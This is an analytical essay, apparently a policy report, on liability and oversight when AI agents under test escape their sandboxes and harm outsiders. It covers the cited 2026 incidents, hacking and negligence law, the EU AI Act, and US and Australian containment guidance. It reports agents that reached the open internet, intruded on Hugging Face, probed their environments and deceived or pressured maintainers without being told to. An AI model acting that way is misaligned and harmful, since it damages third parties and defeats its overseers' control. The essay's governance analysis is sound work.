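SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, agrees with Resnik, with limits, in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). It recommends that boards try to reduce risks to people outside a study when those risks are greater than minimal, and rely on more specialised bodies where they exist. It avoids the word "bystander", which suggests someone standing nearby, because research can also harm people at a distance. Nearly every third party in the 2026 incidents was at a distance. But the advice is for boards already reviewing research on people, so it would not bring most AI tests before a board.

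In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018), Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues drew a different lesson from their work on the Zika panel. Shah told UW Medicine that "no one is on the hook" for bystander risk. She and her co-authors want funding agencies to watch for two kinds of proposal: those that pose a substantial risk to bystanders who can't protect themselves, and those whose risk is disputed and whose value depends heavily on circumstances. A small panel drawn from a national list of reviewers would then examine the proposal and publish its opinion.

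The thousand runs would meet the first condition and probably the second. But the proposal assumes that the funder is separate from the researcher, and an AI company that pays for its own tests would be picking its own reviewers.

Even an independent panel would have trouble representing these bystanders. Some groups have leaders who can negotiate for them, but Hausman warned at OHRP's workshop that others do not. Internet users as a whole have no such leaders. Their governments can speak for them, but an evaluator in one country may harm people in a dozen others. Smaller groups would be easier to represent. The organisations that run GitHub or PyPI know how attacks harm their users and could say which tests they would tolerate on their own services, though they could not speak for a company whose server an agent reaches by some other route.

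### Where the comparison with medicine breaks

The Zika panel could list the main ways the virus might leave the trial and ask what would block each one. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* suggests strict isolation of the volunteers or, failing that, checking whether any local infections match the trial's strain. Unlike a virus, an AI agent may look for another way out when researchers close one, and it also chooses whom to approach once it is outside.

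The agent's choice doesn't make the evaluator less responsible. At OHRP's workshop, Shah mentioned the legal idea of an intervening cause, meaning somebody who acts between the original act and the harm. An infected volunteer who ignores the researchers' instructions might be one, and might deserve some of the blame. But an AI agent can't meaningfully apologise or pay for the damage, so blaming it doesn't help the victim.

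A volunteer may leave a medical trial while still infectious, and Fernandez Lynch argued that researchers must plan for this because they cannot simply hold the person. Evaluators can switch an AI agent off, so they have less excuse for letting one continue for three days.

Medical researchers can also build on earlier trials, because what they learn about a strain of Zika this year should still hold next year. But evidence about an AI agent's restraint applies only to the model that was tested, so any approval based on it should end when that model is replaced.

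Vaccine makers hope to make money, as AI developers do, so profit doesn't distinguish them much. Bystanders were protected in the Zika case because people outside the trial judged it and the funder listened to them. AI developers have usually judged their own tests.

After these changes, some of the standards work better than others. Consent works only for targets the evaluator can name in advance. A ceiling on individual risk works if the evaluator calculates the risk for the people most exposed. That ceiling alone would rule out the thousand runs if the agents concentrated on a few thousand maintainers. Proportion works if the evaluator has to justify each additional batch of runs. Fair sharing becomes mainly a duty to find the people affected and repair whatever harm the evaluator can. Approval by representatives is the hardest to arrange, but the other standards depend on something like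 it, because somebody without a stake in the test has to set the ceiling and judge the benefits.

### Could ordinary law do the job?

A sceptic could argue that research needs no special rules about risk to bystanders. Drivers and factory owners expose strangers to risk every day without a committee's approval, and *Does benefit justify research with children?* points out that transport safety and the storage of radioactive waste raise the same moral question. If an AI evaluator harms someone through carelessness, the victim can sue.

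Fernandez Lynch takes seriously the view that research is not special. Under negligence law, a person must take reasonable care. What counts as reasonable depends on the interests at stake, whether a safer method was available and whether the people at risk could have protected themselves. Someone who took reasonable care is not liable, even if harm followed. Fernandez Lynch concludes that if research is not special, researchers may expose both subjects and bystanders to reasonable risks without their consent.

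The reply is stronger for AI tests than for medicine because liability avoids several of the difficulties just described. A court doesn't need a list of possible victims before the test, since the people harmed come forward afterwards. What counts as "reasonable" can change with each new model without anyone rewriting a rule. Liability also gives evaluators a reason to use their knowledge of their own systems, which an outside committee may not understand. And liability doesn't delay the many tests that harm nobody.

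But victims can come forward only if they notice the attack, and Anthropic's cases showed that they may not. Those who do notice may be unable to trace it to a test. A maintainer who has lost $1,000 worth of time won't spend more than that on a lawyer. If one in ten victims recovered their full loss, the evaluator would pay $8,000 of the $80,000 in harm from the thousand runs.

Courts can also take years to settle what "reasonable" means. Fernandez Lynch accepted at OHRP's workshop that the term is vague and that the law fills it in through precedent. A developer may release several models before the first judgment.

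Charging for risk in advance would deal with some of these problems. Farquhar proposes putting a price on the risks that research imposes on the public. Having to pay that price before its thousand runs would give an evaluator a reason to close the connection even if no victim sued. The money could also compensate people whose losses are too small for a lawsuit. Somebody would still have to estimate the risk and set the price, and the evaluator could not be trusted to do that alone.

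## What do law and official guidance require of testers?

Hacking laws would cover most of what the agents did in 2026 if a person had done it deliberately. It is much less clear that the testers broke these laws, which mainly punish people who meant to enter a computer without permission. Victims can also sue for negligence, but they may struggle to prove it. The EU has binding rules on testing AI in the real world, but these don't cover the kind of test that went wrong. Official US and Australian guidance does cover such tests, but it is voluntary.

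### What prosecutors would have to prove

The main hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and in the United Kingdom it is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The table gives the mental element of four offences, which is what the accused must have intended or known.

| Offence | What the person must intend or know | Where recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, section 1030(a)(2): obtaining information | Intends to access a computer without authorisation | Nowhere |
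| CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(B): causing damage | Intends to access a computer without authorisation | The damage |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 1: unauthorised access | Intends to secure access to a program or data, and knows the access is unauthorised | Nowhere |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3: impairing a computer | Knows the act is unauthorised | The impairment |

A human hacker usually meets these tests easily, because he picks the target and knows it isn't his. In the 2026 incidents, no employee is known to have picked a real victim. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), US prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Department of Justice cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a CFAA charge under current law.

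Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. He is right about how serious the conduct was, but replacing the agent with an employee adds human intent, which prosecutors would have to prove.

Some lawyers think the offence of recklessly causing damage could apply. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a company might be reckless if it switches off a model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some internet access. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the prosecutor must still prove that somebody intended the unauthorised access. A tester who carelessly lets an agent escape did not intend it to enter a stranger's computer.

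Mondaq also cites the case of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program disrupted much of the early internet in 1988. A court upheld his conviction even though the program spread without further direction from him. But Morris wrote it to enter computers he had no permission to use, though he didn't intend so much damage, whereas the testers wanted their agents to attack simulated machines.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that AI companies can no longer plead ignorance, because the same thing has now happened several times. This is a good argument for carelessness but a weaker one for intent, since a carmaker that knows some of its cars will crash does not intend the crashes. The position would change if staff saw an agent inside an outsider's system and let it continue, because they would then know that the access was unauthorised.

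British law leads to a similar result. Under section 1, the accused need not have had a particular computer in mind, so a tester who told an agent to break into whatever it could find online could be guilty. A tester who told it to break into a cyber range would have intended only access that the range's owner allowed. AISI's test comes closer to an offence than the others because AISI knowingly gave hacking agents access to the open internet, but giving them access is different from intending them to use it against a stranger.

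In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order does not change what prosecutors must prove. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that no prosecutor had filed criminal charges over the OpenAI incidents by 13 October. It also reports an inquiry by California's attorney general. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the lack of serious damage made charges less likely, but that assessment dates from early August, before OpenAI published its technical report on the attack.

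### Whose access is it?

A tester might argue that the agent, not the company, entered the victim's computer. A federal appeals court considered a similar question on 4 August 2026, in a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's Comet browser has an agent that can buy things for users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

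In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that the law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which includes people and companies, but that Perplexity's agent was "a tool, not a person". On the evidence so far, the court thought the person accessing Amazon was the user, because the user's own browser contacted Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never did so directly. The court therefore lifted a preliminary order against Perplexity and sent the case back to the lower court.

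National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* stresses that the decision depended on this technical arrangement and gives AI companies no broad immunity. A typical hacking test has no customer in the role that Perplexity's user played. The tester writes the prompt and runs the sandbox that sends traffic to the victim. If the agent is only a tool, the tester is the obvious person to count as its user.

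That still leaves the question of intent. Because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, judges resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favour, even in a civil suit. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* reports that the Ninth Circuit judges worried a novel reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

A victim can bring a civil claim under the CFAA, but must show the same intentional access and at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Hugging Face could probably show that much loss, but a software maintainer who lost only an afternoon of work could not.

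### Suing for negligence

To win a negligence claim, the victim must show that the tester owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm for which the law allows compensation. The victim doesn't have to prove intent.

To hold OpenAI liable for its AI agent's hack of Hugging Face, the victim has to prove that people at the company were careless. The victim would not have to prove this if an employee had done the hacking for OpenAI, because employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that this doctrine does not cover an AI agent, which is neither an employee nor a legal person.

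Weil thought a victim might find it hard to prove carelessness. When he wrote, soon after the attack became public, the best argument against OpenAI was that it had relaxed the model's safeguards, and a court might find that reasonable in a test of hacking ability. Using the August reports, a victim could make a better argument, that restarting the tests was careless even if the test was worthwhile. OpenAI restarted them on 7 July after repairing its package server, and the agents reached the internet the next day. Against Anthropic, a victim could point out that nobody had checked whether the machines were offline.

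US courts sometimes judge carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when:

*cost of the precaution < chance of the harm × size of the harm*

In the earlier example, a barrier costing $500,000 would have prevented about $2.5 million of expected harm, so a developer that left it out would be negligent under this formula. But a victim would need those figures to prove negligence, and Weil notes that the defendant holds the relevant evidence.

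The harm must also have been foreseeable. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who told AFP that proving this "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". The date of a test therefore affects how easy this is to prove. Anthropic's incident in January 2026 came before any of the public disclosures. AISI's agent began its attack on 25 July, four days after OpenAI said that its models were behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

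A victim who proves carelessness may still recover nothing, because English courts and those of many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, where nobody was injured and no property was damaged. The time engineers spend cleaning up after an agent, or a week of work lost by a maintainer, may well count as purely financial loss. This could be a bigger obstacle for most third parties than proving fault.

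None of this has been tested in court. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said on 31 July that he wanted companies to be accountable for such mistakes, but that his company would not sue for now.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

A government agency can act without waiting for a victim to sue. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026).

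A person familiar with the inquiry said the FTC would look for unfair and deceptive practices, demand information and seek testimony from executives. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* adds that the agency took its first steps before OpenAI's July disclosure, so the Hugging Face attack cannot have prompted the inquiry. Mediafax's *SUA deschid o investigație majoră asupra OpenAI și Anthropic*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, says the evaluation organisation METR is also under examination.

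The law on unfair practices fits these incidents better than the CFAA does. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the injury. People whose private data an agent reads during a test have little chance of avoiding the injury, because they don't know about the test.

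The injury must be to consumers, though. Hugging Face's users probably count as consumers more clearly than Hugging Face does, and a government website hardly counts at all. A deception case would depend instead on whether a company misled the public, perhaps about how safely it ran its tests.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has suggested that companies should answer for their AI products. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. His comparison works well when an agent follows instructions, but in the disputed cases the agent did something nobody told it to do. As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

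### What the EU AI Act covers

The laws discussed so far apply after something has gone wrong. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some testers to get approval before they begin testing.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Other EU law, including data-protection law, applies in both cases.

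Article 60 allows providers to test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release. Its main requirements are:

- The provider submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which must approve it. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary, and at most six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.
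- Qualified people oversee the test, and the provider can reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- The people taking part give informed consent, with a narrow exception for law enforcement.

Article 61 requires the provider to tell participants what the test is for, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Participants can refuse to take part or withdraw without giving a reason. The provider must date and document their consent and give them a copy.

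These rules are much stronger than any that applied to the 2026 incidents, but they may not cover a European developer that gives an unreleased general-purpose model a hacking task and an open internet connection. Although most people would call that a test in real-world conditions, Article 3 defines such a test as one of a system "for its intended purpose", carried out to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. The developer could argue that hacking is not the model's intended purpose and that the test measured a dangerous ability, not compliance. On that reading, the test would remain exempt.

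Even if the developer loses that argument, it might not need approval under Article 60, which applies to high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and border control. General-purpose models are not on that list. Someone can use one to build a high-risk system, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, but a hacking test of the model itself is not a test of such a system.

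The consent rules also leave out bystanders. Article 3 defines the subject of a real-world test as a person who participates in it, which covers a job applicant whom the system ranks but not a maintainer whom an agent deceives. The US rules on human subjects have the same gap.

Article 60 requires a provider to report serious incidents during a test. It also makes the provider liable under existing EU and national law for damage the test causes, whether or not the victim took part. But both provisions are part of the article's scheme for high-risk systems.

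A 2026 package of amendments known as the Omnibus mainly postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. When the European Commission proposed the package in November 2025, it also wanted to extend Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. Neither change would make much difference to the hacking tests, because they involve general-purpose models.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A provider might have to report an attack by a model it already sells. But Article 55 sets no procedure for protecting outsiders during the evaluations it requires.

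### Who must tell the victim?

Data breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach. If an agent copies a company's customer records, the company may have to notify its customers and a regulator. The tester is in the intruder's position, and these laws were not written to make intruders report themselves. The company can therefore face legal deadlines over a breach that it learns about only if the tester chooses to disclose it.

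Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most categories of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so they would not include the known effects of the 2026 tests. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. An unexpected escape during some other test might count, but the developer would report it to the state, not to the people affected.

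### The US guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency (NSA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published advice aimed directly at tests like these. Its title, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence because an executive order had told federal agencies to replace the older term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

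The agencies define a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and an event can qualify even if nobody outside is affected. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

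The agencies sensibly include implicit limits. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, but few people would think this allowed them to invent identities and pressure a maintainer. The agencies also mention agents that exploit a misconfiguration caused by human error, which describes Anthropic's incidents well.

"Uninstructed" excludes actions that the operator or an attacker told the agent to take, so the definition is a poor measure of harm to third parties. If a tester instructs an agent to send a thousand deceptive emails to strangers, that does not count as a control incident. Nor does an attack that begins with malicious instructions hidden on a web page, though the victim suffers the same damage as if the agent had acted uninstructed.

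The document sets out ten practices. The table draws on the text and a lawyers' summary, National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

| Practice | Main steps for the tester |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access the task needs; use a strict allowlist where possible; state the scope in the instructions |
| 2. Readiness | Score incidents by severity, run drills, bring in outside auditors and open a channel for reports from outsiders |
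| 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, its software, the host machine and the network; plant decoys that reveal an escaped agent |
| 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from the logs, and attack the monitors to find their weaknesses |
| 5. Evidence | Keep time-stamped logs and the model itself; have people verify the key facts |
| 6. Shutdown | Stop affected agents automatically, pause similar ones and revoke the credentials they used |
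| 7. Recovery | Rebuild from clean copies and check that every control works before restarting |
| 8. Affected parties | Notify those whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, and share timelines and transcripts with them |
| 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties, then report control incidents and near-misses voluntarily |
| 10. The public | Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

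Under Practice 7, testers should confirm that monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work before agents start again. They should also verify that the improved controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. OpenAI's repairs in early July held for about a day, and following Practice 7 might have prevented the worst of the attack on Hugging Face.

The advice on notification also covers owners of systems that an agent used to reach its final target, such as the Modal customer whose application OpenAI's agents took over. The recommended practice on evidence includes cross-checking with models from a different family. This would help with a weakness in the METR and Redwood investigation, which relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol.

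The guidance is less helpful on whether a test should have live access. It recommends an allowlist only "where possible". According to The Vanguard USA, testers should first assess the risks and start only if senior leaders are satisfied. Those leaders, however, work for the organisation that wants the results. The agencies also advise against using AI to attack a tester's own controls if the agent could harm critical systems by going out of scope. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't protect owners of systems that aren't critical.

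Testers don't have to follow these practices, but National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for what counts as reasonable, which could give them some legal force. In a negligence case, a victim could then point to a practice the tester ignored instead of having to prove from scratch what a careful tester does. This would be most useful for tests after October 2026, because a court should judge earlier tests by what testers could have known at the time, though giving software no more access than it needs was already standard advice.

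### The Australian guidance

On 12 November 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*. It focuses on higher-risk tests of hacking ability, where an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where the tester has reduced the model's safeguards. Its readers include the executives who authorise such tests.

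The directorate recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse each tool, permission and connection. Testers should limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. They should also rehearse an emergency shutdown, so that operators know they can isolate the system or stop the test.

The guidance warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. Anthropic's experiments support this, because clearer information restrained Opus 4.7 much more than Mythos 5. The US agencies also recommend clear instructions as one control among many. Testers should write such instructions but build the sandbox as if the agent might ignore them.

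The Australian guidance is narrower because it covers only tests of hacking ability, so it would not apply to a model that sends a false tip to the police while practising filling in forms. The US definition could cover that case, since the agencies list unauthorised communication with outsiders among their examples, but the tester could reply that it had told the model to perform tasks on live pages.

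### Does the US guidance forget the victims?

A co-founder of Mitiga argues in TechRadar that the US agencies wrote their guidance for laboratories and left victims exposed. He counts roughly 30 disclosures by four AI companies between July and October 2026, about half of which involved an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an advanced agent at the time, so none was part of the guidance's main audience.

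He has a commercial interest in this argument because Mitiga is a security company, and several of his ten recommendations are for organisations to monitor accounts more closely and keep better logs. But he is right that a victim's own logs are valuable evidence, because the agent did not write them. He also notices a gap in the practice on shutdown, under which a laboratory revokes the credentials it controls. If an agent has stolen a victim's password, the victim has to change it.

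The agencies did not ignore victims, and the criticism goes too far if it means that they did. Practice 8 covers notifying victims and sharing evidence with them, and practice 2 includes a way for them to contact the tester. It also makes sense to address most of the advice to laboratories, since they can prevent an incident, unlike most outsiders.

Some of his remedies would not help the people with the least protection. For example, he suggests that companies put notification terms in their contracts with suppliers of AI agents, but a volunteer maintainer has no such contract with the organisation whose agent appears in their project.

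The more serious weakness is that victims cannot enforce anything in the document. Because the practice is voluntary, a tester faces no penalty under it for waiting 84 days to tell a victim, as OpenAI did with Australia. Also, a maintainer who receives a strange pull request can use the reporting channel only if he can work out whose agent sent the request.

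## How should limits on live access be set?

A hacking test with reduced safeguards should run without any outside connection unless people independent of the test team approve an exception. An agent that has to use real websites can have access to named sites, as long as something outside its control holds back irreversible actions. These limits combine several proposals because none would have prevented all the 2026 incidents by itself.

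### Disconnection by default

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which has no legal force, recommends that organisations developing, deploying or testing "cyber-capable" models start by disconnecting them from the internet. It also calls for an international body to standardise safer ways of giving models outside access. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, and the reports would eventually become public. Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, counted 499 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

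Disconnecting test environments by default would have kept AISI's agents away from GitHub and left OpenAI's agents with no package proxy to get through. The default alone would have changed little at Anthropic, which already believed its test environments were offline. It helps only if somebody checks that the environments are in fact disconnected, and the scientists also ask for "high-assurance" containment.

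Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia who signed the letter, said that basic measures such as disconnecting the test environment could have prevented some of the breaches, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026). Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, did not sign and sees the incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as evidence of an existential threat to humanity. If he is right, disconnecting the test environment is still a sensible response.

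A more serious problem is that the letter doesn't define "cyber-capable". Irregular says that most leading models could easily break into the real company involved in its customers' incidents. If that ability makes a model cyber-capable, the default covers nearly every leading model, including those that book hotels and answer customers' emails. The scientists accept that some models will stay connected. They say that what these models are allowed to do should reflect how poorly anyone can predict their behaviour, but they leave the details to a body that doesn't exist yet.

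The limits also depend on what "airgapping" means. The scientists define it as disconnecting from the internet, but the stricter definition used earlier also requires the model to run locally. Most outside evaluators couldn't meet that standard, because they reach the model through its developer's servers. A strict rule could therefore leave only developers able to test their models. TechCentral.ie reports that even OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now. It would be more practical to cut off the sandbox except for one narrow, monitored link to the model.

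### Access that someone has to justify

After its incident, AISI adopted a weaker rule that internet access must be "actively justified rather than a default". It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the open connection in its cyber tests was an exception.

This rule keeps live access available and requires little more than writing down a reason. But AISI had a reason in July, when its agents needed to download tools. The rule would have stopped that test only if someone had also asked whether the agents could get the tools another way. Testers should therefore have to justify each destination separately and explain why a substitute won't do.

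AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had completed the first phase of its security work and could resume most evaluations. It had tightened its network controls, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. AISI still published its simulation results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, which suggests that an evaluator can stop its riskiest tests without stopping all useful work.

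Anthropic resumed external cyber testing by 31 August after a pause of several weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It had built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking the action first is important because an alert alone might have come too late for the systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious package. Anthropic also asks its outside evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

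Irregular is expanding its manual review of what models do and setting up a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each test's set-up more clearly with its customers. It wants to recheck invented company names before every run, because somebody may register a matching domain after the first check. These changes are sensible, but Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation that involves thousands of simulations, so staff may skip manual checks.

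Contracts could make some of these checks harder to skip. An SC Media commentary proposes requiring evaluators to notify every customer whose tests used a faulty environment, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. Customers could also ask the evaluator to check whether the fault affected their old runs. Since several developers used Irregular's faulty scenario, Irregular would have had to warn all of them after the first discovery. The owner of the real domain would have benefited less, because it had no contract with anyone involved.

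On 12 October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offered to help the industry develop shared technical practices that could later inform formal standards, and said it was not trying to impose requirements. Voluntary practices can change as quickly as the models do, but a careless developer can ignore them.

### Limits that tighten with capability

AISI's open connection had been an acceptable risk with weaker models, but nobody withdrew it in time. If access depends on capability, the tester has to decide how much access to allow each new model.

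Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros en parte* describes Ava Callegari's proposal to test AI agents in stages. An agent would start with simulated networks and copied services, then move to a monitored environment with authorised destinations and decoy data. Testers would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval for certain actions.

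Hurel and colleagues also match access to risk, but mainly to protect a model from its evaluators. Their framework compares six kinds of access with seven risks, such as model theft, and assigns each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both. The seven risks don't include harm to outsiders during a test, but adding it would be a fairly simple extension.

Biology laboratories have for decades used stricter containment for more dangerous microbes. A US government manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, describes four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, while level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, which are often fatal and spread easily enough to endanger people outside the laboratory. Each level covers staff rules, equipment and building design.

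Two features of this system would work well for AI tests. First, the level depends on the procedure as well as the microbe. Staff may handle ordinary blood samples containing HIV at level 2 but need level 3 to produce the virus in large, concentrated amounts. A model that is safe enough to browse the web with its filters on may similarly need a sealed environment when a tester switches them off. Second, the manual tells laboratories to handle a close relative of a level 4 microbe at level 4 until they have enough data to justify a lower level. AI testers often don't know what a new model can do until they test it, so they could start at the strictest level and relax it as results come in.

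One simple set of levels would be:

| | Product safeguards on | Safeguards reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Model known to be poor at hacking | Named sites, with monitoring | Stored pages and files |
| Model that can break into weakly defended systems, or whose ability is unknown | Named sites, with risky actions held for approval | No outside connection |

Most leading models now belong in the bottom row, so the state of the safeguards would often decide the level.

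Biosafety levels also have limits as a model for AI tests. A microbe doesn't look for ways out of containment, as an AI model might, and a laboratory can work with the same strain for years, while an AI developer may replace its model within months. AI testers therefore need to recheck their containment more than biologists do. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It also has its strongest models continually attack its own containment.

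Even a well-designed level can fail through neglect. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease infected cattle near Pirbright in England, where a government-funded institute and a vaccine company shared a site. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped through leaking drains. The organisations had known the drains were in poor condition but had not agreed to pay to replace them. Anthropic and Irregular divided responsibility for their tests in a similar way, and neither noticed the open connection. Each barrier should have one named organisation responsible for checking that it works.

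### What road tests add

Road testing of self-driving cars is a better comparison than biological containment for agents that need real websites. A biology laboratory tries to keep a microbe away from the public, but a company testing a self-driving car eventually has to put it among people who never agreed to the test.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an employee behind the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software never identified her as a pedestrian because it did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

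The board named the employee's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly, and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The board found that Arizona's weak oversight of road testing also contributed.

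The employee's inattention shows the risk of relying on a person to watch an agent. Irregular's incidents were so rare that someone watching for them would see almost entirely normal activity and could easily miss one. A human watcher is useful as one of several safeguards, but an automatic block should not depend on that person noticing a problem.

Uber's disabled braking also resembles the disabled filters in AI tests. A tester may have good reasons to switch off a safeguard, perhaps because it interferes with the system under test, but should have a working replacement first.

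Harm is easier to notice when testing self-driving cars on roads than when testing AI agents with live access. A car is in one place, other road users can see it, and the victim of a crash normally knows about it. An agent may run as a thousand copies and break into a company without anyone there noticing. AI testers therefore need much better records than makers of self-driving cars do.

The board wanted Arizona to make companies apply for permission to run road tests, with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators. Someone testing an AI system could submit the same kind of plan, listing the likely accidents and what would stop each one.

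### Approval by an independent body

The international body the scientists propose would write standards and keep records, but would not approve individual tests. Walsh compares this with aviation, where the whole industry learns from each accident, and he told Australia's ABC that countries could share reports without adopting the same regulations, according to Arab48. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed a council to assess models with other G7 ministers, but the council is still only an idea.

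An independent approver could refuse a test that its organisers badly want to run. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board may review OpenAI's decisions. Their members probably know its systems better than outsiders would, but they belong to the organisation that wants the results. Outsiders also find things that insiders miss. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October.

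Government approval isn't always independent. At Pirbright, the ministry that licensed the site also paid for research there. AISI would have a similar conflict of interest if it approved its own tests, but it could reasonably review a developer's tests.

The main drawback of requiring approval is delay. If approval took 30 days, as the EU allows for some real-world tests, it would take 10 to 15 times as long as a typical Irregular evaluation. Developers might then run fewer outside evaluations, which would reduce safety. Approving a range of tests in advance, as suggested earlier for ethics boards, would avoid most of this delay. The approver could then review individually only those tests that combine reduced safeguards with live access, which should be rare.

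The approver also needs the power to stop tests after they begin. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a self-driving car company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The state said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. An AI tester that needed a permit would have a stronger reason to report a failure honestly, provided that hiding one had worse consequences for it than reporting it.

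### Liability, insurance and compensation

Lawmakers could make testers pay for any harm their agents do outside the declared boundary, without requiring victims to prove carelessness. This rule, called strict liability, would give testers a reason to compare the cost of a better barrier with the full cost of the harm it could prevent.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the Tempe crash, which shows how quickly liability can work when the harm is obvious. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the employee behind the wheel later pleaded guilty to endangerment. An AI company shouldn't be able to blame whoever was watching the agent, because managers decide how many safeguards that person has.

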